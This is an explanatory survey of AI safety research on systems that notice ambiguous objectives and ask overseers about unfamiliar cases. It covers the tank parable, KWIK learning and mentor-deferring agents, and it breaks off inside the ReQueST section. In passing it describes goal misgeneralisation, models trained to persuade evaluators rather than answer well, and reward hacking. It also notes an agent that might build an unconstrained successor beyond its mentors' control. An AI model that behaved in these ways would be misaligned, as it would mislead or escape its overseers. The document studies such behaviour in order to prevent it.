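# AI systems that detect ambiguous objectives and ask for clarification by probing unfamiliar cases

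## What an ambiguous objective is, and what asking about it would involve

An AI system's *objective* is what people want it to achieve. They convey it by labelling examples, rewarding some results over others, and writing instructions or rules. An objective is *ambiguous* when its training data or wording fits two or more interpretations that require different behaviour in some case. For example, if a classifier is trained on photographs of house cats and dogs, the photographs don't determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat.

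That example comes from *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. Taylor wanted a classifier that would report the ambiguity instead of guessing. A system that does this *abstains*, meaning it outputs "I don't know", written ⊥ in the technical literature. It can then put a *query* to its *overseer*, whoever can answer its questions (some papers say mentor, operator or user). A query is often a request to label a single case. Since the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers have looked for systems that would find such ambiguities themselves and ask about them before acting. In some proposals, the system invents test cases unlike anything in its training data.

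### The tank parable

A common illustration is a story about an army that wants a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph woods with tanks in them on a sunny day, and the same woods without tanks on a cloudy day. The trained network sorts the pictures perfectly, including ones the researchers had held back from training. It then fails on new pictures because it has learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

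This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story that disagree about the decade, the army, the tanks and the weather, and finds no primary source for any of them. The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s that the network being presented had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have found out whether he was right. The same essay argues that a modern image network would be unlikely to fail in quite this way, because engineers routinely even out brightness and start from networks already trained on huge, varied collections of pictures.

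As a parable it has the advantage of being small enough to work through completely. Call any property along which inputs differ a *feature*, and the set of all inputs the system could face its *input space*. Two yes/no features, "there is a tank" and "it is sunny", divide the input space into four cells, and the training pictures fill two of them. A *hypothesis* is one candidate rule for what the overseer wants that fits the data so far. Four hypotheses fit:

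| Picture | Label in training | Rule "tank" | Rule "sun" | Rule "both" | Rule "either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sun | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No tank, cloud | no | no | no | no | no |
| Tank, cloud | none | yes | no | no | yes |
| No tank, sun | none | no | yes | no | yes |

More pictures of the kinds in the top two rows would not help, since all four rules give them the same labels. One label from each of the bottom rows is enough to identify the intended rule. If the overseer says yes to a tank under cloud, that eliminates "sun" and "both". If the overseer then says no to sunlit, empty woods, that eliminates "either" and leaves "tank".

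The number of rules that fit the training data grows very quickly with the number of features. With *n* yes/no features there are 2ⁿ cells, and if the training data cover only two of them, 2 to the power (2ⁿ − 2) rules fit. Suppose ten features always varied together, so that every tank picture was sunny, taken in the morning, shot from the left, and so on, and every empty picture was the opposite on all ten. Then 1,022 of the 1,024 cells are untested, and the number of rules that fit has 308 digits. If the system can't rule any of them out in advance, each label settles only one cell, so it must ask 1,022 questions to be certain.

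An assumption about the rule can greatly reduce the number of pictures the system needs to ask about. Suppose it assumes that the overseer's rule depends on exactly one of the ten features. Only ten hypotheses then fit, and the system needs at most four pictures to choose among them, because each answer can eliminate about half of those that remain. The first picture, for example, could match the tank set on five features and the empty set on the other five. But if the real rule is "a tank, unless it is one of ours", the system will confidently reach a false conclusion. The assumption that the true rule is among the hypotheses the system considers is called *realizability*, and much of the argument about these methods depends on it.

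Real datasets rarely leave a cell empty, but they do have *sparse regions*, parts of the input space with few or no training examples. A sparse region may cause no harm for years, until there is a *distribution shift*, meaning that the inputs met in use come to differ from those seen in training, as the army's new photographs did.

### From pictures to goals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case that, unlike the tank example, is documented. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The report calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. It distinguishes this from *goal misspecification*, in which the goal people supply is itself a poor proxy for the one they intended. Its example of misspecification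 is human feedback that made AI systems better at convincing evaluators without improving their answers. In the coin case, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" fitted the agent's training equally well, so there was an ambiguity to ask about. Feedback that consistently favours persuasive wrong answers may leave no such ambiguity, and a search for one could find nothing.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) sets out the worry about goals, as opposed to pictures. Suppose people try to teach a very capable system what is valuable by giving high ratings to real cases of happy human beings and low ratings to real cases of pointless suffering. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are valuable, in which case the system has reason to build animatronic dolls that imitate happiness. Nobody thought to include a doll with a low rating because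 it seemed too obvious.

Such a gap is worse in a goal than in a classifier for another reason. The tank network only sorts the pictures people give it, but a system that searches for the highest-rated outcome seeks out unusual ones. Soares cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that such a search tends to push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. He illustrates this with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their size, and their moral worth. Almost all human experience lies in one small region, where the objects are people about two metres tall. The number of objects is highest far outside that region, where they are tiny and have no moral worth. The optimiser therefore moves towards the part of the input space where the training data are thinnest.

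Soares concludes that a safe learner must be able to identify new, plausibly relevant dimensions on which it has no training data, and query its operators about them. He lists how to find those dimensions, given a set of rated outcomes, as an open problem, and warns that a system might try its operators' patience by asking about differences nobody cares about. He and Benja Fallenstein had already described the same problem in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, where they called it "ambiguity identification". They suggest asking about cases that, like a tank under cloud, resemble the earlier training data but differ along the ambiguous axis.

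In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*, a name they credit to Soares and Fallenstein. They define it as training a system to detect, and notify people of, cases whose classification the training data leave highly underdetermined. They want robust techniques for doing this automatically and for "querying the user only when necessary". The limit on queries matters because a system that always asks would be useless, even though it would never miss an ambiguity. They also have in mind guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", which is far more than engineers usually expect of a classifier.

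A more recent definition covers goals that developers convey by reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares the training objective *U* with some other goal *Ũ*. The training environment is ambiguous between the two goals if, under every distribution used in training, exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are best for both. Suppose that under some other distribution every policy that is best for *Ũ* does very badly by *U*, and that the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training. The paper proves that this method may then return an agent that pursues *Ũ* in new conditions. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the proof does not establish which goal they would favour.

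An experiment with present-day language models shows that identical examples can lead to different values, depending on what the model learned before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote chat transcripts that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The preferences fit a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers trained one copy of a base model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same cheese transcripts. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-America positions on politics. Because the researchers created this difference deliberately, the result doesn't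 show how often models pick the wrong reading by accident. It does show that writing down the reasons in advance can resolve an ambiguity, which works where somebody has already noticed that the examples need explaining.

### Requests in words

Instructions can have the same defect. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) uses "task ambiguity" to describe any case where more than one task is consistent with what the model receives, whether examples or a written prompt. For written requests, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification. An ambiguous request leaves unclear which problem the user means to pose, while an underspecified request poses a clear problem but omits a fact needed to solve it. For example, someone might ask for the right dose of a drug without mentioning the patient's weight.

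The paper adds that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the request, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace. That seems right for a sentence with two meanings, but not for training examples. If every picture with a tank is sunny and every picture without one is cloudy, nothing in the pictures indicates that "sun" was a possible target, and a learner that has settled on brightness gets every example right.

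### The basic loop

Most proposals share a loop of four steps. The system finds several readings that fit what it has, finds or builds a case on which they differ, asks the overseer about that case, and updates. MIRI illustrates it with points on a plane, four of them positive and four negative. Several different boundaries separate the two groups. A new point arrives that falls on the positive side of some boundaries and the negative side of others, so the system asks for its label and discards the boundaries that got it wrong. (KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", turns this into a game with provable guarantees.)

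Finding the readings is harder than the diagram suggests, because a learner normally stops at the first rule that works. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, offers some tentative ideas. One is to block the concept the learner has already found and see whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same data. For example, if the tank network could not use brightness, it might learn to detect the tanks. Another is to look for features that the positive examples share but the learned concept does not include.

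*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition of the separating case. Its example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and "go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, one that calls for the same behaviour in most training mazes. A maze is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best achievable true score by more than *C*. In this example, the mazes that distinguish the two goals are those with the cheese outside the corner. The constant *C* is useful for designing questions because it excludes disagreements too small to be worth asking about.

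Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a reliable reward for the true goal is available in such mazes, and their method trains on them directly. A system that asks needs the overseer to judge the unfamiliar case, and sometimes the overseer cannot. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels, all of them correct. The labels fit both "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say". These readings give different answers only on code whose flaw is too subtle for the engineer to notice, and there the engineer's answer would support the second reading, which is the wrong one.

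### How this differs from active learning

Much of the loop resembles *active learning*, an established branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label, so that it needs fewer labels. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that an active learner could select or synthesise a picture of a tank under cloud, and that a single label would eliminate the brightness rule. But they object that active learning methods usually assume either that the set of hypotheses is very simple or that later inputs come independently from a distribution available during training. An enemy who starts disguising tanks after hearing about the classifier breaks the assumption about inputs.

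Arbital makes a different distinction, based on the purpose of the questions. In the tank example, brightness is a very simple concept, so the learner probably finds it before anything to do with tanks. Like a textbook active learner, it then queries the edge of that concept by showing the overseer fields of random pixels at intermediate light levels. The overseer has no idea what is going on and answers "not a tank" each time, so the learner concludes that only quite sunny light levels count. Every answer is true and reduces the learner's uncertainty, but only about the boundary of the wrong concept. The overseer needs a system that would "notice when there's more than one plausible idea that describes the boundary".

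The entry leaves open whether these are different problems, and later evidence suggests that the answer depends on what the learner already knows. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used a plain active learning rule, which requests labels for the inputs on which the model is least confident. One of the datasets it used is close to a real tank problem. The dataset's makers edited photographs of land birds and waterbirds onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to classify the bird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so classifying the background nearly always gives the same answer.

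When the image network was pretrained on a large, general dataset, the rule picked out the mismatched pictures far more often than chance would. The network needed a fifth as many labels as it did with random selection to reach the same accuracy, and it scored 11 percentage points higher with equal numbers of labels. The gains were smaller on three other datasets, where random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels. Networks without pretraining did no better with the rule, or did worse. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network already represents bird and background as separate features. They found that a linear classifier could identify both from its internal state much more easily than from an untrained network's.

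So an ordinary measure of uncertainty can find a second concept when the learner has the features to represent it, and the failure Arbital describes looks more like that of a learner starting from scratch. However, the experiment's task was easier than the parable's in one way. One training picture in twenty showed a bird on the wrong background, so the pool already contained cases that separated the two concepts, and the system only had to choose them. In the parable, the army had no photograph of a tank under cloud, so a person or a system would have had to think of that case.

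### Four views

People disagree about how to run the loop. Some think a system should ask whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree. In practice, the hypotheses are often an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same data, and disagreement between them is treated as a sign of uncertainty. Others think the system should construct unfamiliar cases and ask about them before it acts, for instance to improve a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how highly the overseer would rate an outcome. A third view is that asking should follow from uncertainty about what people want, so the system asks when the *value of information*, the expected gain in results from getting an answer before acting, outweighs the drawbacks of asking. Still others think capable models mainly need to be trained to ask.

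## The view that a system should ask whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree

Most learning methods aim to be right nearly all the time, which is good enough when later successes can make up for an early failure. Conformal prediction, for example, gives each input a set of plausible labels that, under suitable assumptions, contains the right label about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues reject this level of reliability as a safety standard because they have in mind systems where even one error could matter greatly.

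The stricter alternative is to act only when every hypothesis that fits the data gives the same answer. If the true rule was among the initial hypotheses and the overseer answers correctly, the overseer's answers will never eliminate it, so any answer that all the remaining hypotheses share must be right. If two remaining hypotheses disagree, either might be the true rule, so a system that must avoid any risk of error has to abstain in exactly those cases.

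### The KWIK protocol

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this idea into a game between a learner and its environment. Both know the set of hypotheses *H*, an error tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ. The environment secretly picks the true rule from *H*. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The environment presents an input.
2. The learner either predicts the true rule's output for that input or answers ⊥.
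3. If the learner predicts and is off by more than ε, it loses the whole game.
4. If it answers ⊥, it observes the true output, possibly with some noise.

The learner may lose with probability at most δ, and it may answer ⊥ only a limited number of times over the whole game. The environment may choose the rule and inputs that are worst for the learner.

One standard framework in learning theory assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Another allows hostile inputs but only limits the number of mistakes. KWIK is unusual because it allows hostile inputs, forbids mistakes and limits the number of questions. Its guarantee therefore holds even if the distribution shifts or an enemy disguises tanks, as long as the true rule is in *H*. However, the learner cannot choose which cases it sees and can ask only about the current one.

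When *H* is finite and the answers contain no noise, a simple *enumeration algorithm* wins the game. It keeps a list of surviving hypotheses, which starts as all of *H*. For each input, it computes every survivor's prediction. If they all agree, it outputs that prediction. If they differ, it outputs ⊥, observes the true output and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, because differing predictions can't all be right. The true rule is never deleted, so the algorithm asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions.

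Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present without another, the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight but doesn't know who the two are. With ten patrons there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorised what each group did might need to observe all of them. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the enumeration algorithm needs at most 89 observations. In practice it would need fewer. For example, if a group of three fights, the instigator is one of the three and the peacemaker is one of the seven who are absent, which leaves 21 of the 90 possibilities.

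Some sets of hypotheses can require all |*H*| − 1 questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives the example of rules that accept every number up to some unknown limit. Suppose there are 1,000 possible limits and the inputs arrive in increasing order. Each answer may eliminate only the lowest remaining limit, so the learner could ask 999 times. If it could choose its own cases, it could start in the middle, halve the possibilities with each answer and finish in ten questions.

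### What the guarantee costs

KWIK also covers rules with numerical outputs. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent must find the cheapest of three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three features, with weights unknown to the agent. It tries the middle route, which costs 13. Ordinary regression on that trip estimates a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes, so the agent takes the middle route forever, although the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner checks which costs the data determine. The top route contains a stretch whose features are not a linear combination of those it has seen, so that stretch could cost anything, and one trip is enough to find out. With *d* features, at most *d* stretches can be new in this sense, so *d* observations are enough.

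Noise greatly increases the number of answers needed. For linear functions, the bound rises from *d*, the number of features, to roughly *d*³/ε⁴, where ε is the error tolerance, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of features multiplies this bound by eight, and halving the error tolerance multiplies it by sixteen. Even a single case can need many answers if overseers are inconsistent. The paper's formula requires 185 independent answers to estimate the probability of approval to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

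For some simple rules, the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of features. A *conjunction* is a rule that is true only when several conditions all hold. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn any conjunction over *n* yes/no features with at most *n* + 1 mistakes by answering "no" whenever it is unsure. A KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power *n*/2. Sayedi and colleagues show why with an even simpler family, rules that are true of exactly one input out of 2ⁿ. Until the learner has seen that input, it must answer ⊥ to each new input, because any of them might be the one. With 20 features, that could mean 1,048,575 questions, whereas a learner that answered "no" every time would know the rule after one mistake.

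Sayedi and colleagues therefore allow a few mistakes. Their algorithm counts how many surviving hypotheses are in the minority on each input. It asks if the minority is large and otherwise goes with the majority, so a mistake eliminates nearly all the hypotheses. With one permitted mistake, the bound on questions falls from |*H*| − 1 to about √(2|*H*|). For a million hypotheses, that means at most about 1,400 questions instead of 999,999, and a second permitted mistake reduces the number to about 300. This trade-off suits a spam filter, but it defeats the purpose of asking whenever hypotheses disagree, because the one permitted mistake might be irreparable.

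The guarantee is also limited to simple rules. According to *reliable prediction*, an Alignment Forum entry, it is hard to prove that a KWIK learner exists for anything more complicated than a small finite set of hypotheses or a class of linear predictors.

### Unanimity without listing every hypothesis

A system can't go through its hypotheses one by one when there are infinitely many. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) avoids this problem for systems that translate English questions into database queries. Its motivating example is a user who asks how many painkillers to take, where "don't know" is a much better answer than a wrong number.

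The system learns from pairs of phrases and translations, without any indication of which word produced which part of the translation. Many word-by-word mappings fit such data. The system answers only when all of them agree, which the paper calls the *unanimity principle*. They can agree even on phrases the system has never seen. Suppose it has translations for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". Subtracting the first translation from the second and adding the third gives the translation of "area of Ohio". Every mapping that fits the three examples must produce this result, even if the mappings differ on what "of" contributes.

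To check unanimity, the system compares only two mappings. It finds one well inside the set of mappings that fit, then picks another at random from a small ball around the first. If the two agree on an input, then with probability 1 all the others do too. This works because the set is convex and each prediction is a linear function of the mapping. If predictions varied anywhere in the set, two points chosen in this way would almost certainly reveal it. (Ensembles of neural networks also compare a few models that fit the data, but without a proof of this kind.)

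On GeoQuery, a standard collection of questions about US geography, every answer the system gave was correct. It recovered 70% of the individual predicates (the building blocks of a query) and 59% of the complete queries. The theorem did not guarantee this perfect precision, because the real questions violated the model's assumptions. However, translating short questions about geography is very different from judging whether a plan is acceptable, and a system that left two in five queries unanswered would need a lot of an overseer's time.

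### Asking when a case is far from familiar ones

An agent in the real world may never meet exactly the same situation twice. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore asks when its mentor (the overseer) has not yet dealt with a similar situation.

In their model, the agent receives one input at each of *T* steps and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The *payoff* of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all *T* steps, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of doing so. The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of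 avoiding catastrophe over all *T* steps minus the agent's. As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks should fall to zero.

Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which lets the agent learn about inputs it hasn't asked about. Suppose the agent faces input *x* and does what the mentor would do at an earlier input *x′*. Its payoff then differs from the payoff of the mentor's own action at *x* by at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs, where *L* is a constant. Advice about one input is therefore nearly as good for a very similar input, and becomes less reliable as the distance grows.

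This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of inputs on which the agent asks a question falls to zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows *L* and all the inputs in advance.

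The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into *f* small sections, where *f* is larger than the number of questions the agent can ask but much smaller than the number of steps, *T*. Each section has its own safe action, which reveals nothing about the safe actions in neighboring sections. The agent therefore has no information about most sections and chooses wrongly a fixed fraction of the time. Local generalization limits the added risk from each wrong choice to at most *L*/2*f*, but the agent takes so many of these small risks over *T* steps that its chance of survival approaches zero.

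The positive theorem adds a limit on how complicated the mentor can be. The mentor's policy must belong to a class of policies that the agent knows, and one of two further conditions must hold:

- The class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that a hostile sequence of inputs can force on the best possible learner.
- The class has finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that its policies can label in every possible way, and the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that they can't concentrate too heavily in any small region.

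Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero. It keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the class, and uses the weights to pick one that proposes an action. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answer, which makes wrong actions rare. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every stored case in which the mentor took the proposed action, which keeps the loss from each wrong action small.

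Avoiding catastrophe is only part of what people want from an agent, since a surgical robot could avoid every surgical disaster by never operating. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where an action can permanently close off some states and nobody resets the agent. In one example, an agent chooses between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and cannot tell which is which without help. Under some earlier definitions of regret, an agent stuck in the low-reward state would count as a success, because it does as well as anyone could from there. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

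The paper proves that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than *T*, under the same conditions on the mentor's policy class and with local generalization applied to how actions change the state. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe for every permitted payoff function also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The authors believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

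The number of questions is only just within the target, however. It grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the system would ask about 534,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. *T* would have to reach 10²² before it asked at only one step in ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that collecting a set of examples in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

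### Giving unlikely hypotheses a veto

Bayesian methods attach a probability to each hypothesis instead of keeping or deleting it. This raises the question of how improbable a hypothesis must be before a system may ignore its objection. In the 2016 talk published by MIRI, Taylor approached this by supposing that the system's prior *Q*, its initial probabilities for the possible rules, is wrong, and that there is some unknown correct prior *P*. She then assumed that *Q* contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that for every rule *f*,

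*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k*

for some number *k*. The system may badly underestimate the truth, but by no more than a factor of *k*.

So if the system gives probability *q* to the rules under which an action would be disastrous, the correct probability is at most *kq*. With *k* = 1,000, a system that must keep the real risk below one in a million should act only if its own estimate is below one in a billion, so even a hypothesis with a small probability can block an action. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a system could avoid catastrophes this way and still perform well in at least some settings, but the work was unfinished.

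*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a complete agent built on a similar principle. The agent assigns probabilities to models of the world. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can also defer to a mentor. To decide whether to defer, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

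In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never be the first to cause a given event, although the mentor might be. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but a program must be able to recognise it within set limits on time and memory.

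The proof uses a twin of the true world model that is identical until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation made before the event can distinguish the twin from the true model. If β is high enough for the twin to stay among the models the agent considers, every plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent must find another plan or defer. The theorem bounds the chance of failure by (1 − β) divided by the product of a constant for the event and the prior probability of the true world model. If the agent gives the true model a lower prior probability, it must be more pessimistic for the same bound, which is the same penalty that *k* imposes in Taylor's condition.

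*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler way to get a similar effect. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as nothing unprecedented happens. It still considers −*L* possible if something unprecedented does happen, and it has little to gain that could outweigh that risk. A mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random for stretches of exploration, which begin with probability 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000.

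The agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only about *T* to the power ⅔ of the first *T* steps, whereas Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold only in the limit. The safety theorem depends on how simple an event is to describe. If the shortest program that recognises the event is *K* bits long, and *L* is at least 2 to the power *K* plus a constant, the agent will never cause the event before a mentor does. Each additional bit doubles the *L* required, and a larger *L* makes the agent more timid.

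Neither Bayesian agent can distinguish a disaster from a welcome surprise. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may be unable to achieve a result that requires better than human performance if its mentors can't achieve it. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### When the true rule is not among the hypotheses

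The main objection is that the guarantees assume realizability. As Taylor points out in the talk, a system's hypotheses have to fit inside the system, and the actual universe doesn't. Suppose the bar in the KWIK example has two instigators. The owner's observations might narrow the 90 possibilities down to one pair that includes only the first instigator. One hypothesis can't disagree with itself, so the algorithm never asks again, and it confidently predicts a quiet evening whenever the second instigator comes in without the first. The algorithm can discover that its hypotheses are inadequate only if an answer eliminates all of them. But it gets answers only by asking, and it asks only when hypotheses disagree, so it asks less when its set of hypotheses is too narrow, even though it should then ask more.

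Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) addressed it in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* by allowing an approximation error, so the learner's hypotheses need only be close to the truth. They show that efficient learning in this sense still leads to efficient reinforcement learning, but learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems. Allowing approximation also doesn't suit every kind of mistake. A hypothesis that gets the cost of a road slightly wrong is a good approximation, but an overseer would not say the same of one that labels a single lethal action as safe.

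The Bayesian agents instead use an enormous set of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter's agent can consider every world that a computer program could simulate, including random ones, so it is hard to object that the real world has been left out. But neither this agent nor Ebtekar and Cohen's is computable, so nobody can run them. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate this kind of reasoning well enough to adapt the idea, but nobody has yet tested whether the guarantees would still hold under the approximation.

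The distance-based results partly avoid the objection. They need no model of the world, only a known class of policies that includes the mentor's. If the mentor's policy falls outside that class, the theorem no longer applies, because nothing limits how often the agent is wrong. But the agent still acts without asking only when the mentor has chosen the same action in a nearby case, so local generalization still limits the harm from each mistake. Many small risks can add up to a catastrophe, as the impossibility proof shows, but this is a milder failure than the bar owner's, because his single surviving hypothesis can be completely wrong about a case unlike any he has seen.

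The approach still depends on an assumption about which cases count as close. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 millimetres across and the other 3.1. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone will treat the spots as nearly identical despite their different risks. The agent needs a perfectly reliable measure of how far its situation is from earlier cases, though it doesn't need to know the right way to represent that situation. The 2025 paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. A detector that compared only appearances would treat Soares's happy-looking doll as very close to a happy person, and the agent would not ask.

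## The view that a system should construct unfamiliar cases and ask before it acts

A learner in the KWIK game can ask about a case only when it actually faces it. If a self-driving car first notices its uncertainty when a lorry jackknifes ahead, nobody has time to answer, and an emergency stop may be no safer than a guess. An agent that learns from reward by trial and error has a worse problem, because it must crash before it can learn that crashing is bad.

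Some researchers therefore want the system to invent unfamiliar cases and ask about them before it acts. The overseer can then take a day to think about a crash that is only hypothetical and has hurt nobody. The system can also choose the most revealing cases, which is why the learner that chose its own cases needed so few questions in the earlier example with 1,000 possible limits. The army in the tank parable could have waited years to see a tank under cloud, but a system that can generate a picture of one can ask about it immediately.

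### How ReQueST builds a question

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). They illustrate it with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Suppose every training case has an empty track or a train already heading for the smaller group. A consequentialist, who counts the deaths, and a deontologist, who refuses to cause a death by diverting the train, then agree about every case. They disagree only when the train is heading for the larger group and the other track is occupied, so the system should ask about that case even if it rarely happens.

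The agent starts without knowing how its actions change the world, what the user wants or which states are unsafe. To invent plausible cases, it needs a *generative model*, a model that can produce new examples resembling its data. The system acts at random for a while, without the user, and learns to predict what follows from what. The model then assigns a probability to any *trajectory* τ, a sequence of states *s* and actions *a*:

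*p*(τ) ∝ *p*(*s*₀) × *p*(*s*₁ | *s*₀, *a*₀) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *a*₁) × …

The reward model is an ensemble of neural networks (four in the experiments) that train on the same labels but start from different random weights. Each network estimates the probability that a step is good, neutral or unsafe. The system averages these estimates and assigns a fixed reward to each category.

Ideally, the system would ask the question whose answer most improved the agent's performance in use. Nobody can calculate that without knowing where the agent will be used, so ReQueST replaces it with four simpler objectives and builds one trajectory for each:

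- *High uncertainty.* The networks disagree about this trajectory as much as possible, so a label is likely to change the reward model.
- *High reward.* This is the behaviour that the reward model rates best. If the user thinks it is bad, they have found a mistake that the agent would otherwise have exploited, which researchers call *reward hacking*.
- *Low reward.* This is the behaviour that the reward model rates worst. It supplies examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data.
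- *High novelty.* This trajectory is as far as possible from those the user has already labelled, whatever its predicted reward.

To measure uncertainty, the system compares each network's probabilities with the ensemble's average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If all four networks give a state a 50% chance of being unsafe and a 50% chance of being neutral, the score is 0. If two are certain that it is unsafe and two are certain that it is neutral, the average is the same, but the score is 0.69. The score therefore reflects only disagreement between the networks, not doubt or error that they share. Checking for novelty partly makes up for this, since even with one surviving hypothesis, the bar owner could have noticed that tonight's group was unlike any he had seen.

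A search for maximum disagreement can end in nonsense, such as the fields of random pixels in Arbital's version of the tank example. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory that maximises

*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ)

where *J* is one of the four objectives, *p* comes from the generative model and λ sets the weight on realism. Some invented figures for the tank classifier show how much depends on λ:

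| Picture | *J* (disagreement) | log *p* | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.69 | −50 | **0.69** | 0.19 | −49.31 |
| Tank under cloud | 0.60 | −10 | 0.60 | **0.50** | −9.40 |
| Tank in sun | 0.00 | −5 | 0.00 | −0.05 | **−5.00** |

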